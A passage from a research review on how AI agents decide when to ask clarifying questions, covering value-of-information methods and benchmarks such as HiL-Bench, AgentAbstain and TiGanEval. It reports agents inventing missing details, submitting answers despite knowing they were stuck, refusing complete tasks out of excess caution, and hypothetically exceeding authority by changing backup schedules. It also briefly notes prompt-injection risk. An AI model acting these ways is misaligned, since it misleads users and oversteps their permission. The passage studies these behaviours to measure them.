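| Agent told about the tools' parameters | 55.7% | 2.56 |
| SAGE-Agent | 59.7% | 1.39 |

Active Task Disambiguation chooses questions by comparing possible solutions, while ProCOT prompts the model to look for ambiguities before acting. SAGE-Agent's reported 7–39% gain in coverage is relative, and its improvement over the strongest alternative was four percentage points. Coverage varied widely, with reported spreads of more than 20 points, so the evidence that SAGE-Agent asks fewer questions is stronger than the evidence that it gets better results. It also averaged 1.08 questions on requests that already contained everything it needed, about half as many as the other methods, though the answers could add little.

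*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) addresses a case these two methods leave out, in which the user can correct the agent after it acts. Its method, REVOIR, uses a language model to propose possible intentions, score how well each fits the conversation, and simulate the user's replies. REVOIR then compares asking first with acting and receiving a correction. If corrections take little effort, acting can be the quickest way to learn what the user wants.

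In tests on ambiguous factual questions with a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, REVOIR needed fewer questions and corrections in total when the simulated user could correct answers than when its first answer was final. Every other method needed more. But a correction only helps if the user notices the mistake in time, and users are less likely to do so with a missing backup than with a wrong answer in a conversation.

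Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also compared REVOIR with a version that used information gain and one that asked until its uncertainty was low enough. With GPT-5.4-mini, when the first answer was final, both came close to REVOIR in correctness but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. This supports the case for considering what an answer will be used for, because the alternatives represented the user's possible intentions in similar ways to REVOIR.

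In a second test, agents planned cooking tasks for users with hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% of new users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask, and asked roughly a fifth as many questions. Without the examples, it satisfied 49.5%, about the same as an agent that always asked, but it asked roughly one-eleventh as many questions.

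### When the estimates are wrong

All these methods depend on probabilities that may be wrong, and when errors are serious, overconfidence does much more damage than excessive doubt. Suppose the agent is 95% sure that "old" means age when the true figure is 70%. It calculates an expected loss of 0.5 for guessing, which is lower than for asking or looking first, so it guesses. Its real expected loss is 3, while looking and then asking would have meant a loss of 0.9. Now suppose the true figure is 95% but the agent thinks the readings are equally likely. It looks and then asks, for a loss of 0.9, when the expected loss from guessing was 0.5.

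Dong and colleagues checked how often the models' top choices were right at different levels of stated confidence. Confidence matched accuracy reasonably well for animals but less well for medical diagnosis, where mistakes were most serious. This check covers only the top choice, but the value of asking a question depends on the probabilities of all the choices.

An agent can also confuse uncertainty about the request with uncertainty about how to carry it out. An agent told to delete old files may know which files the user means but be unsure of the right command, and asking what "old" means would not help. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore prompts models to assess their confidence in an action separately from their uncertainty about the request.

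A more basic problem is that the agent may never consider the right reading. If every age cutoff it considers would delete the orders backup, it calculates that asking about that file has no value and deletes it without asking, however accurate its probabilities for those cutoffs are.

Each method gets its possible readings of a request from a different source, which affects what an agent is likely to miss. Dong and colleagues supply the list in advance. SAGE-Agent considers only readings that its tools can express, so with a deletion tool that accepts only a number of days, it couldn't consider that "old" might mean "replaced by a newer copy". REVOIR's model can propose new readings after each message from the user, but if all its initial readings point to the same action, it may act before the user can mention another. An open question such as "What do you mean by old?" can reveal a reading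 the agent has missed, though it takes more effort to answer than a choice between two options.

The burden on the user is also hard to know. Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to every question, while REVOIR bases the penalty on length. In REVOIR's main factual tests, questions of up to 100 words and answers of up to 50 carried no penalty. Neither approach distinguishes five questions in one message from five separate interruptions. *ASPI* found in prompt injection tests that waiting for an answer can also make an agent easier to manipulate.

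However, a rough estimate of a question's cost is often enough for the agent to choose what to do. With the other original figures unchanged, looking and then asking is best when that cost is between about 0.83 and 3. Below that range the agent should ask at once, and above it the agent should look and then guess. Horvitz avoided some of the guesswork by letting LookOut's users set the utilities or the thresholds themselves.

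These methods also look only one step ahead, so they can miss questions whose answers are useful only in combination. Suppose the agent doesn't know which of two servers the user means or which of two definitions of "old" applies, and all four combinations are equally likely. Acting on the wrong combination causes a loss of 10, while doing nothing causes a loss of 4. With no answers, the agent's best option is to do nothing. One answer reduces the expected loss from acting to 5, so doing nothing is still better, and an agent that looks one step ahead would never ask the first question. Yet both answers together would reduce the loss from 4 to 0, and asking for them adds only 2. *Active Collaborative Filtering* (2012) gives a similar warning about recommendation systems that ask users to rate products.

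### How timing changes the value of a question

An answer is worth less once the agent has acted on an assumption. Suppose the loss of 10 in the backups example comes from ten disputed files, each worth 1. Before the agent starts deleting by age, an answer is worth 3. After it has permanently deleted seven of the files, an answer can protect only the other three and is worth 0.9, which is too little to justify asking.

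Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, describe this effect with a simple bound:

VoI(t) ≤ VoI(0) × (1 − C(t))

C(t) is the share of the agent's actions up to time t that depend on the missing information. The bound assumes that the agent cannot undo those actions. Information about the goal affects almost everything the agent does, so it should lose value quickly. Information about an input, such as which data file to use, may affect only some steps.

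To test this, the researchers used 84 incomplete tasks from Pu and colleagues' collection. They prevented the agents from asking questions and supplied the missing information at set points, defined relative to the usual length of a run with full information. This separates the value of an answer from the agent's ability to recognise that it needs one. The table shows the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds. MCP-Atlas tests the use of external tools, and SWE-Bench Pro tests software repair.

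| Task and missing information | No answer | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

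On MCP-Atlas, information about the goal was very useful when it arrived 10% of the way through a task, but much less so at 30%. Gulati and colleagues conclude that any answer after the halfway point leaves an agent worse off than no answer. Their SWE-Bench Pro results contradict this, because goal and input information still helped at 90%. This is probably because a programmer can rewrite code after learning what the user wants, so early work is easier to change than the bound assumes. Each row covers only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so small differences between neighbouring columns mean little.

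Asking immediately isn't always best either. Trinh and colleagues found that agents often discover gaps only by examining the environment. It is therefore sensible to ask after any quick, read-only search, but before the first action that depends on the answer and is hard to undo. On the backups task, the agent would read the scripts and list the files, then ask before the first disputed deletion.

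When to ask also depends on the user's attention. Horvitz found that people spent longer reading long emails before they were ready for scheduling help, so LookOut waited longer to offer it on those emails. An agent could similarly save a minor question for a natural break if it has other work that doesn't depend on the answer.

Gulati and colleagues also recorded how often three models from late 2025 asked questions without being prompted to, using 100 sessions of simulated office work for each model. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The researchers consider these questions too late for information about goals, but they base this mainly on results from MCP-Atlas. On the office tasks, the success rate was 0.11 when the goal was supplied 10% of the way through and 0.12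 when it was never supplied, so there is little evidence that asking earlier would have helped in those sessions.

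## How is an agent's asking measured?

The simplest measure is the clarification rate, the share of runs in which an agent asks the user at least one question. Any question counts, so on the backups task, "Would you like a summary by email?" raises the rate as much as "What do you mean by old?" The rate also doesn't reflect whether the agent needed to ask, so an agent that asks a question about every complete request can score as high as one that does so for every request that is missing information.

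The rate also varies greatly with the task. Pu and colleagues gave agents incomplete tasks and a tool for questioning a simulated user, a program that answers in the user's place. They report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 73% of runs on MCP-Atlas's tool-use tasks, 79% in a simulated office and 11% on software repair. The rate can also depend on how questions are counted. Their analysis of the questions lists a question in 167 of 300 MCP-Atlas runs, or 56%. The 73% would fit a count of tasks on which at least one of three runs contained a question.

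### Question precision, gap recall and Ask-F1

A better measure has to check what the agent asked about. This requires a list of the real gaps in each task, which researchers can compile if they plant the gaps themselves. Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, the first version of the HiL-Bench paper, define three measures on this basis:

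Question precision = questions that concern a real gap / all questions asked

Gap recall = gaps that the questions resolve / all gaps in the task

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the backups task has three gaps: what "old" means, which server to use and whether finance backups are exempt. An agent asks what "old" means and whether the user wants a summary by email. Its precision is 1/2, its recall is 1/3 and its Ask-F1 is 40%.

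Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. In the paper's example, an agent asks 50 questions on a task with five gaps. Four of the questions concern real gaps and each resolves a different one, so precision is 8% (4 of 50) and recall is 80% (4 of 5). The ordinary average would be 44%, but Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 / 0.88, or 14.5%.

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so an agent can't score well by asking about everything. But on a task with five gaps, an agent that asks one good question and guesses the other four answers has a precision of 100%, a recall of 20% and an Ask-F1 of 33%. This is higher than the score of an agent that asks 50 questions and leaves one gap to a guess. Whether the first agent should score higher depends on the losses from questions and wrong guesses. If every guess is wrong and adds a loss of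 10, and each question adds a loss of 1, the total is 41 for the first agent and 60 for the second. If each question adds only 0.5, the totals are 40.5 and 35, so the second agent does better. Ask-F1 is the same in both cases because it gives every question and every gap equal weight.

A smaller weakness of the formula is that precision counts every relevant question, including a second one about the same gap, so an agent could raise its precision by repeating a question that had already worked.

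### How HiL-Bench works

Half of HiL-Bench's 300 tasks are software repairs from SWE-Bench Pro, and half are questions from BIRD that the agent answers by querying a database in SQL. The researchers chose tasks that leading models could nearly always solve with full information. Annotators then planted the 1,131 gaps described earlier, three to five in each task.

Each gap had to meet seven criteria. It had to be realistic, fit the existing task and make the result wrong if left unresolved. It also needed one exact answer that did not appear anywhere in the agent's environment, was not practical to guess and did not follow from the answer to another gap. Annotators could not remove a standard setting such as "three retries", because an experienced programmer might guess it. Independent reviewers checked every task in five or six rounds. The researchers also ran reference models on the tasks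 and kept only those that the models passed at most 5% of the time without asking. At least one model had to pass about 90% of the time when given all the answers.

These rules make failures easier to interpret, but they mean asking is the right response to every planted gap. HiL-Bench therefore cannot test whether an agent recognises gaps it could safely fill with an assumption or by reading a file.

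The agent asks questions through a tool called ask_human. The tool uses another language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, to compare each question with the list of gaps. If the question targets a gap, the tool returns the stored answer. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question", as it does for very broad questions. A question that covers several gaps gets an answer to only one of them, which puts agents at a disadvantage if they group their questions into one message, though this might suit a busy user.

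Elfeki and colleagues compared the tool's decisions with human labels. When it accepted a question, it was right 97% of the time, but it accepted only 91% of the questions it should have. If these errors are independent, an agent that asks one good question about each of four gaps would get all four answers on the first attempt in 69% of runs. The agent could rephrase a rejected question, but the rejection would still lower its precision.

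Trinh and colleagues, who maintain the benchmark's public ranking, say the system prompt tells agents that a knowledgeable person is available and instructs them to ask about anything they can't resolve themselves. The scores therefore measure how well agents ask when told to, which could differ from how often they ask unprompted.

A fair test also has to give agents access to the environment. Without it, Claude Opus 4.6's recall on the database tasks fell from 63% (61% in the paper's revised version) to 11%, so a test that used only the written request would have missed most of what this model could find.

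### Results for four models

In the first version of the paper, four models passed 64% to 91% of tasks when given full information. When they had to decide when to ask, the best passed 38% of the database tasks and 12% of the software tasks. A task counts as passed if at least one of three runs succeeds (pass@3).

The table gives Elfeki and colleagues' revised figures. Question counts are averages per task. For comparison, database tasks have an average of 4.0 gaps and software tasks have 3.6.

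| Task and model | Passed, full information | Passed, asking | Gap recall | Question precision | Ask-F1 | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database, GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% | 1.0 |
| Database, GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% | 1.7 |
| Database, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% | 6.6 |
| Database, Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 4.5 |
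| Software, GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% | 1.5 |
| Software, GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% | 1.8 |
| Software, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% | 2.7 |
| Software, Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% | 4.7 |

The revised figures are also more reliable. The first version gave software Ask-F1 scores of 35.7%, 37.9%, 41.6% and 28.2%, for the models in the same order, but none of these is the harmonic mean of the precision and recall printed beside it. Some precision figures also changed substantially. For GPT-5.3-Codex on database tasks, the first version gave 25%, less than half the revised figure. One question per task at that precision could have resolved only about 6% of the gaps, but the paper reported 15%.

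The two GPT models asked fewer than two questions per task, too few to resolve most of the gaps even if every question had been relevant. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro asked more and resolved more, but all four models resolved less than 40% of the gaps in the software tasks. Elfeki and colleagues suggest that models have learned so many common programming patterns that they fill gaps in software tasks with them by default, whereas an undefined business term in a database question is easier to recognise as a gap.

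Ask-F1 and the pass rate can rank agents differently. On the software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest Ask-F1 but the highest pass rate. With both kinds of task combined, GPT-5.4 had a higher Ask-F1 than GLM-5.1 (34% against 30%) but passed fewer tasks (9% against 21%). GPT-5.4 asked more precise questions, while GLM-5.1 resolved more gaps. Of the two, only resolving gaps helps an agent pass, because it must resolve every gap in a task.

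### How the models failed

To see why runs failed, Elfeki and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 classify more than 3,600 of them. Its labels were consistent when it repeated the work (Cohen's kappa 0.93), but this doesn't show they were right. The researchers also checked random samples themselves and report no systematic disagreement with its labels.

The GPT models' reasoning failures usually came from acting on false beliefs without noticing that they were missing information. On database tasks without a tool for asking a person questions, wrong beliefs accounted for 76% of GPT-5.4's reasoning failures and 88% of GPT-5.3-Codex's. With the tool, the shares were 84% and 79%, so being able to ask changed them little. In one run, GPT-5.4 had to find "mentorship" badges but searched for badges of any kind. In another, it matched "stable economic conditions" to a database column that the documentation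 said did not exist.

Claude Opus 4.6 more often noticed that something was wrong but failed to act on it. It explored at length, using up to five times as many tokens (units of text) as other models, and often did not run the query it needed. In an alignment failure, an agent pursues the wrong goal or invents information. Elfeki and colleagues report that in nine of the model's 20 alignment failures on database runs (45%), a small sample, it recognised that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway.

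Gemini 3.1 Pro asked many broad questions on database tasks, but the answers helped it act. Without the question tool, it had 50 tool-use failures, including 28 in which it never made the key call. With the question tool, it had 17 failures, including three in which it never made that call. The paper stresses that wrong parameters accounted for 82% of the remaining failures, compared with 38% before, but the number of such failures fell from 19 to 14. On software tasks, the question tool brought no similar improvement.

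Elfeki and colleagues conclude that each pattern depends on the model, not the task. The database results fit this, but they also report that the models failed in much more similar ways on software tasks. All the runs used the same harness, SWE-agent, so the comparison cannot separate the model's effect from the harness's.

### Newer scores

Newer models score far higher. In early December 2026, Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 led the public HiL-Bench ranking with 79.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3% and Grok 4.7 with 76.0%. The margins of error are about four percentage points, so the order of these three is uncertain. The scores appear to be pass rates for both kinds of task combined, because the scores for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex (9.7% and 4.3%) match the paper's combined pass rates of 9% and 4%.

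Claude Opus 4.6 now scores 38.3%, up from 24% in the revised paper, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 35.3%, up from 20%. Both models had already been released when the paper appeared, so the researchers probably changed how they ran or scored them. Comparing scores within the current ranking is safer. In that ranking, Claude Fable 5.2 passes twice as many tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, but progress has not been steady, since Claude Opus 4.8 scores 35.3%, lower than Opus 4.7 at 41.7%.

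A small improvement in asking can raise the pass rate by much more, because an agent can pass only if it gets every answer. Suppose a task has four gaps, the agent resolves each one independently, and it always solves the task once it has all the answers. With a recall of 60%, it would resolve all four gaps in 13% of runs and have a 34% chance of succeeding in at least one of three runs. With a recall of 80%, it would resolve all four in 41% of runs and have a 79% chance of succeeding at least once in three. An increase in recall of this size could therefore produce most of the rise in pass rate between Claude Opus 4.6 and the current leaders.

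The pass rate also doesn't penalize unnecessary questions. An agent could top the ranking by asking about everything, and this would show only in its precision. Developers can also train models to ask, as Elfeki and colleagues did with a smaller model, and 200 of the 300 tasks are public.

In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in commercial harnesses. They raised the pass rate of GPT-5.5 in Codex from 7% to 53% by changing its instructions and tools for asking.

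### How LHAW checks whether a gap matters

HiL-Bench relies on annotators to decide which gaps matter. LHAW, the method of Pu and colleagues, automates most of this work and uses trial runs to check the result. It has three steps:

1. A language model divides a complete task into pieces of information. It gives each piece two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1, for how much damage a wrong value would do (criticality) and how easily an agent could work it out (guessability). Pieces with the highest criticality × (1 − guessability) are the best candidates for removal.
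2. The model deletes one or more pieces, or replaces them with vague or generic wording. For example, a spreadsheet task specifies sky blue, with an exact colour code, for the header cells. The three altered versions give no colour, "a specific shade of blue" and "an appropriate color".
3. Agents attempt each incomplete task several times, and the researchers compare the results.

The third step produces the outcome-critical, divergent and benign labels described earlier. If all the runs fail but reach the same result, another model checks whether the removal has created a different, complete task. The researchers discard such tasks.

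With Gemini 3 Flash on office tasks, 173 of the 229 versions made with vague wording were labeled outcome-critical, compared with 146 of the 233 made by deletion.

Trial runs can show whether a gap affects the work, which the task's wording alone can't. But the results depend on which agents are tested and how many times. With three runs, an agent that guesses correctly one time in five would fail all three about half the time, making the gap look outcome-critical. The labels also don't transfer fully between models. On the software tasks labelled outcome-critical, GPT-5.2 never succeeded without asking, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% without asking.

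The collection has 285 incomplete tasks, of which 121 are outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign. The simulated user has the removed details and answers only questions about them. For anything else, it tells the agent to use its best judgement.

The table shows pass@3 results for the 100 MCP-Atlas tasks. The last column is the gain from asking, in percentage points, divided by the total number of questions across all runs.

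| Model | Full information | Incomplete, no user | Incomplete, with user | Asked | Gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% | 0.15 |

Every model regained much of its lost score, but none returned to its full-information score. Part of the remaining gap arises because Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 had already solved. These three models therefore have full-information scores of 100% by construction and might do worse on a second attempt.

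Asking raised the pass rates of GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 32 percentage points each, but GPT-5.2 asked about 480 questions and Sonnet 186. Gain per question captures this difference, while the pass rate alone does not. Asking helped mainly on outcome-critical tasks, where pass rates rose from 8–14% to 52–76%. On benign tasks, the models already passed at least 90%, and asking brought no consistent improvement.

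However, an agent can get a high gain per question by asking very little. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest gain per question in the study, 0.24, on the office tasks, where it asked about 20 questions and improved by 4.8 points, or roughly four more tasks solved. Gain per question is also an average, so it doesn't show that additional questions help less. When a note in the prompt described the user as a busy executive, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 124 questions on MCP-Atlas and its partial-credit score rose by 16.7 points. Without a note, it asked 186 and gained 23.3 points. With a supervisor waiting to answer, it asked 266 and gained 25.6. The first 62 extra questions added 6.6 points, and the next 80 added only 2.3.

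Small gains may not come from asking. On the software tasks, Gemini 3 Flash never asked a question, yet its partial-credit score was seven points higher when the tool was available. That difference must come from chance or some other effect of adding the tool, and it is as large as several of the gains the study reports for models that did ask.

Pu and colleagues also used a language model to look for faults in the questions agents asked on MCP-Atlas. The most common fault was putting several questions into one. Among runs with at least one question, the language model flagged unnecessary questions in 38% of GPT-5.2's runs and 8% of Gemini 3 Flash's. It flagged asking too little in 21% of GPT-5.2's runs and 31% of Gemini 3 Flash's.

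### How AgentAbstain exposes excess caution

Every HiL-Bench task contains gaps, so the benchmark can't show whether an agent would interrupt the user over a complete request. AgentAbstain, by Liu and colleagues, tests this with 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. In one task of each pair, the agent has everything it needs and should act. The other task makes a single change to the request, the environment or the tools, so the agent should refuse or ask. For example, a user wants a briefing based on the approved 2024 draft of a policy, but the file's own records give the version as 2024 while a separate register gives 2025.

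The main measure is paired accuracy, the share of pairs in which the agent handles both versions correctly. An agent that always acts or always asks scores 0%. An agent that acts with probability p regardless of the task, and otherwise asks, gets both right with probability p × (1 − p), which is at most 25%.

Liu and colleagues check the tool-call log to see whether the agent took the critical action, and use a language model to judge whether the agent's final message amounts to a refusal or a question. The table gives results for three of the 17 models and the average for all 17.

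| Model | Correct when it should act | Correct when it should hold back | Paired accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 had almost the same paired accuracy but made different errors. Gemini more often acted when it should have held back, while Claude more often failed to complete a task it should have completed. Claude was the only model that did better at holding back than at acting. Measuring only the clarification rate would have made it look like the best model, because that rate leaves out failures on complete tasks.

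Some of those failures may reflect a lack of skill rather than excess caution, since an agent can try to act and still miss a required step. Liu and colleagues therefore also consider only the pairs in which an agent completed the version that called for action, and report how often it correctly held back on the other version. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 77.6% of these pairs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 65.7%. This helps separate restraint from ability, but it excludes the tasks on which an agent was too cautious to act.

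Only some of the benchmark's eight scenarios concern ambiguity. Averaged over the 17 models, paired accuracy was 51% when a required detail was missing and 39% when the requested action was ambiguous. This agrees with Pu and colleagues' finding that agents notice missing information more easily than vague wording. Across all eight scenarios, average accuracy was lowest when evidence conflicted (28%) and highest when the agent lacked a suitable tool (67%).

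Agents also showed little sign of adjusting to the stakes. Among tasks where they should have held back, they refused or asked in 63% of those that involved changing something and 62% of those that involved only a report. An agent that weighed the expected loss from acting would usually be more careful with changes, which can be harder to undo than a mistaken report.

AgentAbstain gives the same credit for a flat refusal as for a precise question, and it doesn't test whether the agent could use an answer to finish the task. A program generated all the tasks, though three people each reviewed a sample of 100 task pairs and judged 94% to 98% of the pairs well designed. Each model attempted each task only once, so the results don't show how consistently an agent would make the same choice.

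### How an agent could score well without good judgement

Each measure captures part of what a user wants, and most are more informative in combination. The table shows what each one leaves open.

| Measure | What it captures | How an agent could score well without good judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification rate | How often the agent asks anything | Ask a question in every run |
| Question precision | How many of its questions concern real gaps | Ask about one obvious gap and guess the rest |
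| Gap recall | How many real gaps its questions resolve | Ask about every detail |
| Ask-F1 | The balance between precision and recall | Ask about the easy gaps and guess the ones where mistakes do most harm |
| Pass rate with a user available | Whether the agent gets the answers and completes the work | Ask about everything, or guess correctly where the tasks allow it |
| Gain per question | How much each question improves results on average | Ask very rarely, and only when the benefit is obvious |
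| Accuracy when it should hold back | Whether the agent refuses or asks when action is unjustified | Refuse every task |
| Paired accuracy | Whether the agent tells complete tasks from ones it should not carry out | Recognise that something is wrong, then refuse without asking a useful question |

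## What goes wrong when agents guess?

An agent that guesses wrong can produce something the user didn't want, act on the wrong object, or do something the user never allowed. On the backups task, it might compress the old backups when the user wanted them deleted, or delete backups from the wrong server. It might also delete the right files and then cut back the company's backup schedule to save space, which exceeds its authority even if the new schedule is sensible.

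One command can produce a wrong result, act on the wrong target and exceed the agent's authority, but these harms need different tests. Researchers can detect a wrong result by checking the finished work, and a wrong target by checking what changed in the environment. To detect exceeded authority, they also need a record of what the user allowed.

### Building the wrong thing

In software repair, automated tests can show whether a change does what the user wanted. *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used 500 bug reports and feature requests from SWE-Bench Verified, a collection from which reviewers had already removed unclear reports. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to summarize each report, leaving out enough that a coding agent couldn't solve the problem from the summary. On average, the summaries kept about 18%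 of the original words.

Agents then worked under three conditions:

- **Full:** the agent gets the original report and hints from the developers' discussion, and has no way to ask questions.
- **Hidden:** the agent gets only the summary and has no way to ask questions.
- **Interaction:** the agent gets the summary and must question a simulated user who has the full report, up to three times.

Claude Haiku 3.5 solved 26.8% of the problems with interaction. The researchers report that this was up to 74% better than with the summary alone and nearly 80% of its success rate with the full report, which implies that it solved roughly 15% with the summary and 34% with the full report. Removing the detail therefore more than halved the model's success rate, and asking recovered about three-fifths of the loss. Claude Sonnet 3.5 also reached about 80% of its full-report success rate by asking, while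 DeepSeek-V2 reached 59% and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%.

These models date from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. *Ambig-SWE*, the version published in 2026, adds two models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen 3 Coder. Both still did significantly worse when they asked questions than when they had the full report, and Claude Sonnet 4's gain from asking was only just statistically significant (p = 0.03). Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that the relative gain from interaction shrinks as models become more capable. This may be because models that are better at programming can reproduce a bug and work out some of the missing detail themselves.

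The lost successes are an upper limit on the harm from guessing, because an agent that fails may have run out of steps rather than guessed wrong. The simulated user also knew which files needed changing, and agents given the full report weren't told this. This mattered little for Claude Sonnet 3.5, which learned file locations in only 9% of cases. DeepSeek-V2 learned them in 31% of cases, and solved 13% of those problems but only 5% of the rest.

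The interaction condition required agents to ask questions, so it doesn't show whether they would ask by choice. A separate experiment gave agents either the full report or the summary and varied what the prompt said about questions. When the prompt didn't mention them, the models almost never asked any. When it said they could ask if anything was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 still asked no questions on 44% of the summaries. This fell to 18% when the prompt stressed that success depended on asking, and the model asked questions on only 3% of the full reports. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, whatever the prompt.

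Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Ask*, studied a smaller gap, a missing or faulty value in a tool call. If a user asks about today's weather without naming a place, the weather tool still needs a location, and they found that agents tend to make one up. The tool then returns a real forecast for the wrong city without reporting an error.

To learn how requests go wrong, researchers had ten volunteers write 1,000 requests for 100 online tools. Of the faulty requests, 56% lacked key information, 17% contained errors, 15% asked for something the tools couldn't do, and 11% could be read in more than one way, for example because they named a film with several versions. The researchers then built NoisyToolBench by introducing these faults into 200 clear requests.

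On requests that lacked key information, OpenAI's o3-mini never asked a question under a standard prompt, and it made the right tool call in 16% of cases. When prompted to look for gaps and ask about them, it asked the right question in 78% of cases and made the right call in 54%. Under the standard prompt, GPT-4o asked the right question in 52% of cases and made the right call in 48%.

These models are also old. NoisyToolBench shows that agents often proceed without the information they need, but it doesn't measure how often they invent it, because the scores count only correct calls. Some of o3-mini's failures, for example, could be runs in which it made no call at all.

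### Following the wording or delivering the outcome

An agent can also build the wrong thing by doing exactly what the user asked. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The user tells an agent to "Add a retry module to pay again". The shop's logs show that most of the timed-out payments went through and only the confirmation was lost, so a simple retry would charge those customers twice.

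Asking the user may not help here, because the user doesn't know about the lost confirmations. In HiL-Bench and Ambig-SWE, by contrast, the simulated user has every missing detail. In this case, the agent has to infer from the instruction that the user wants a checkout that charges each customer once, then read the logs to find out how to achieve that.

Incomplete instructions seem to be common. Liu and colleagues examined 100 real conversations between users and coding agents, and found that 56% of the opening instructions left out requirements that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later, an agent could have inferred 52% from the project itself. For the other 48%, it would have had to ask, guess or make a first attempt for the user to react to.

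The TiGanEval benchmark has 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks. Each has five requirements that an agent can discover from files, records or experiments. The opening instruction reflects a user's partial and sometimes mistaken understanding. It never covers more than two of the five requirements, and in 39% of tasks it covers none. After an unsuccessful submission, the simulated user notices a consequence, such as a double charge, and gives a new instruction. The agent can submit up to four times.

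The table shows how often five of the twelve models met all five requirements. In the "literal" condition, the prompt told the agent to treat the instruction as complete. In the "evidence" condition, it told the agent to infer what else the work needed.

| Model | Literal, first attempt | Evidence, first attempt | Evidence, within four attempts | Full specification, first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
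| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% | 64.1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 9.4% | 10.9% | 31.3% | 78.1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 3.1% | 21.9% | 59.4% | 75.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 18.8% | 25.0% | 60.9% | 81.3% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 10.9% | 28.1% | 62.5% | 81.3% |

The eight strongest models succeeded on their first attempt 53 to 67 percentage points less often with the partial instruction than with the full specification, even when the prompt encouraged inference. Success required meeting all five requirements, so the drop looks larger than it would if each requirement were scored separately. With the partial instruction, GPT-5.6-Sol still met 49% of the individual requirements on its first attempt, compared with 89% with the full specification. All eight models met more of the individual requirements, by 16 to 34 points, when they treated the instruction as evidence than when they followed it literally.

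The models often failed to fix a problem even after the user complained about it. They fixed 45% of the reported problems in their next submission and another 15% in the one after. They fixed the remaining 40% in neither, yet the same models met 84% of those requirements when the specification stated them. When they failed, they had usually fixed the symptom but not its cause. On the payment task, a model making this mistake would correct the one order that the user complained about but leave the retry module charging for other orders twice.

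Liu and colleagues also read 100 failed runs. In 25, the agent invented a rule although the project documented a different one. In another 21, the agent's own test run printed a violation that the agent never fixed. In ten, the agent built the user's mistaken belief into the work although the records contradicted it. In all these runs, the agent had seen the correct information or could have looked it up. A further 24 runs, mostly by small models, failed through repeated calls or similar problems before the agent had to infer anything.

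The size of the drop is partly due to the design, since the researchers built every task around an instruction that leaves out most requirements. The figures show what happens when an instruction's wording doesn't match the outcome the user wants, and the 56% from real conversations is better evidence of how often that happens.

### Hitting the wrong target

In server maintenance, a plausible action on the wrong object can be worse than no action. Ji and colleagues built UnderSpecBench to measure this in coding agents that run computer systems. It has 69 groups of tasks, such as deleting old branches of a code repository or rolling back a release. Each group is modelled on a documented incident, security flaw or tool behaviour. One of the incidents is GitLab's accidental deletion of its production database in 2017.

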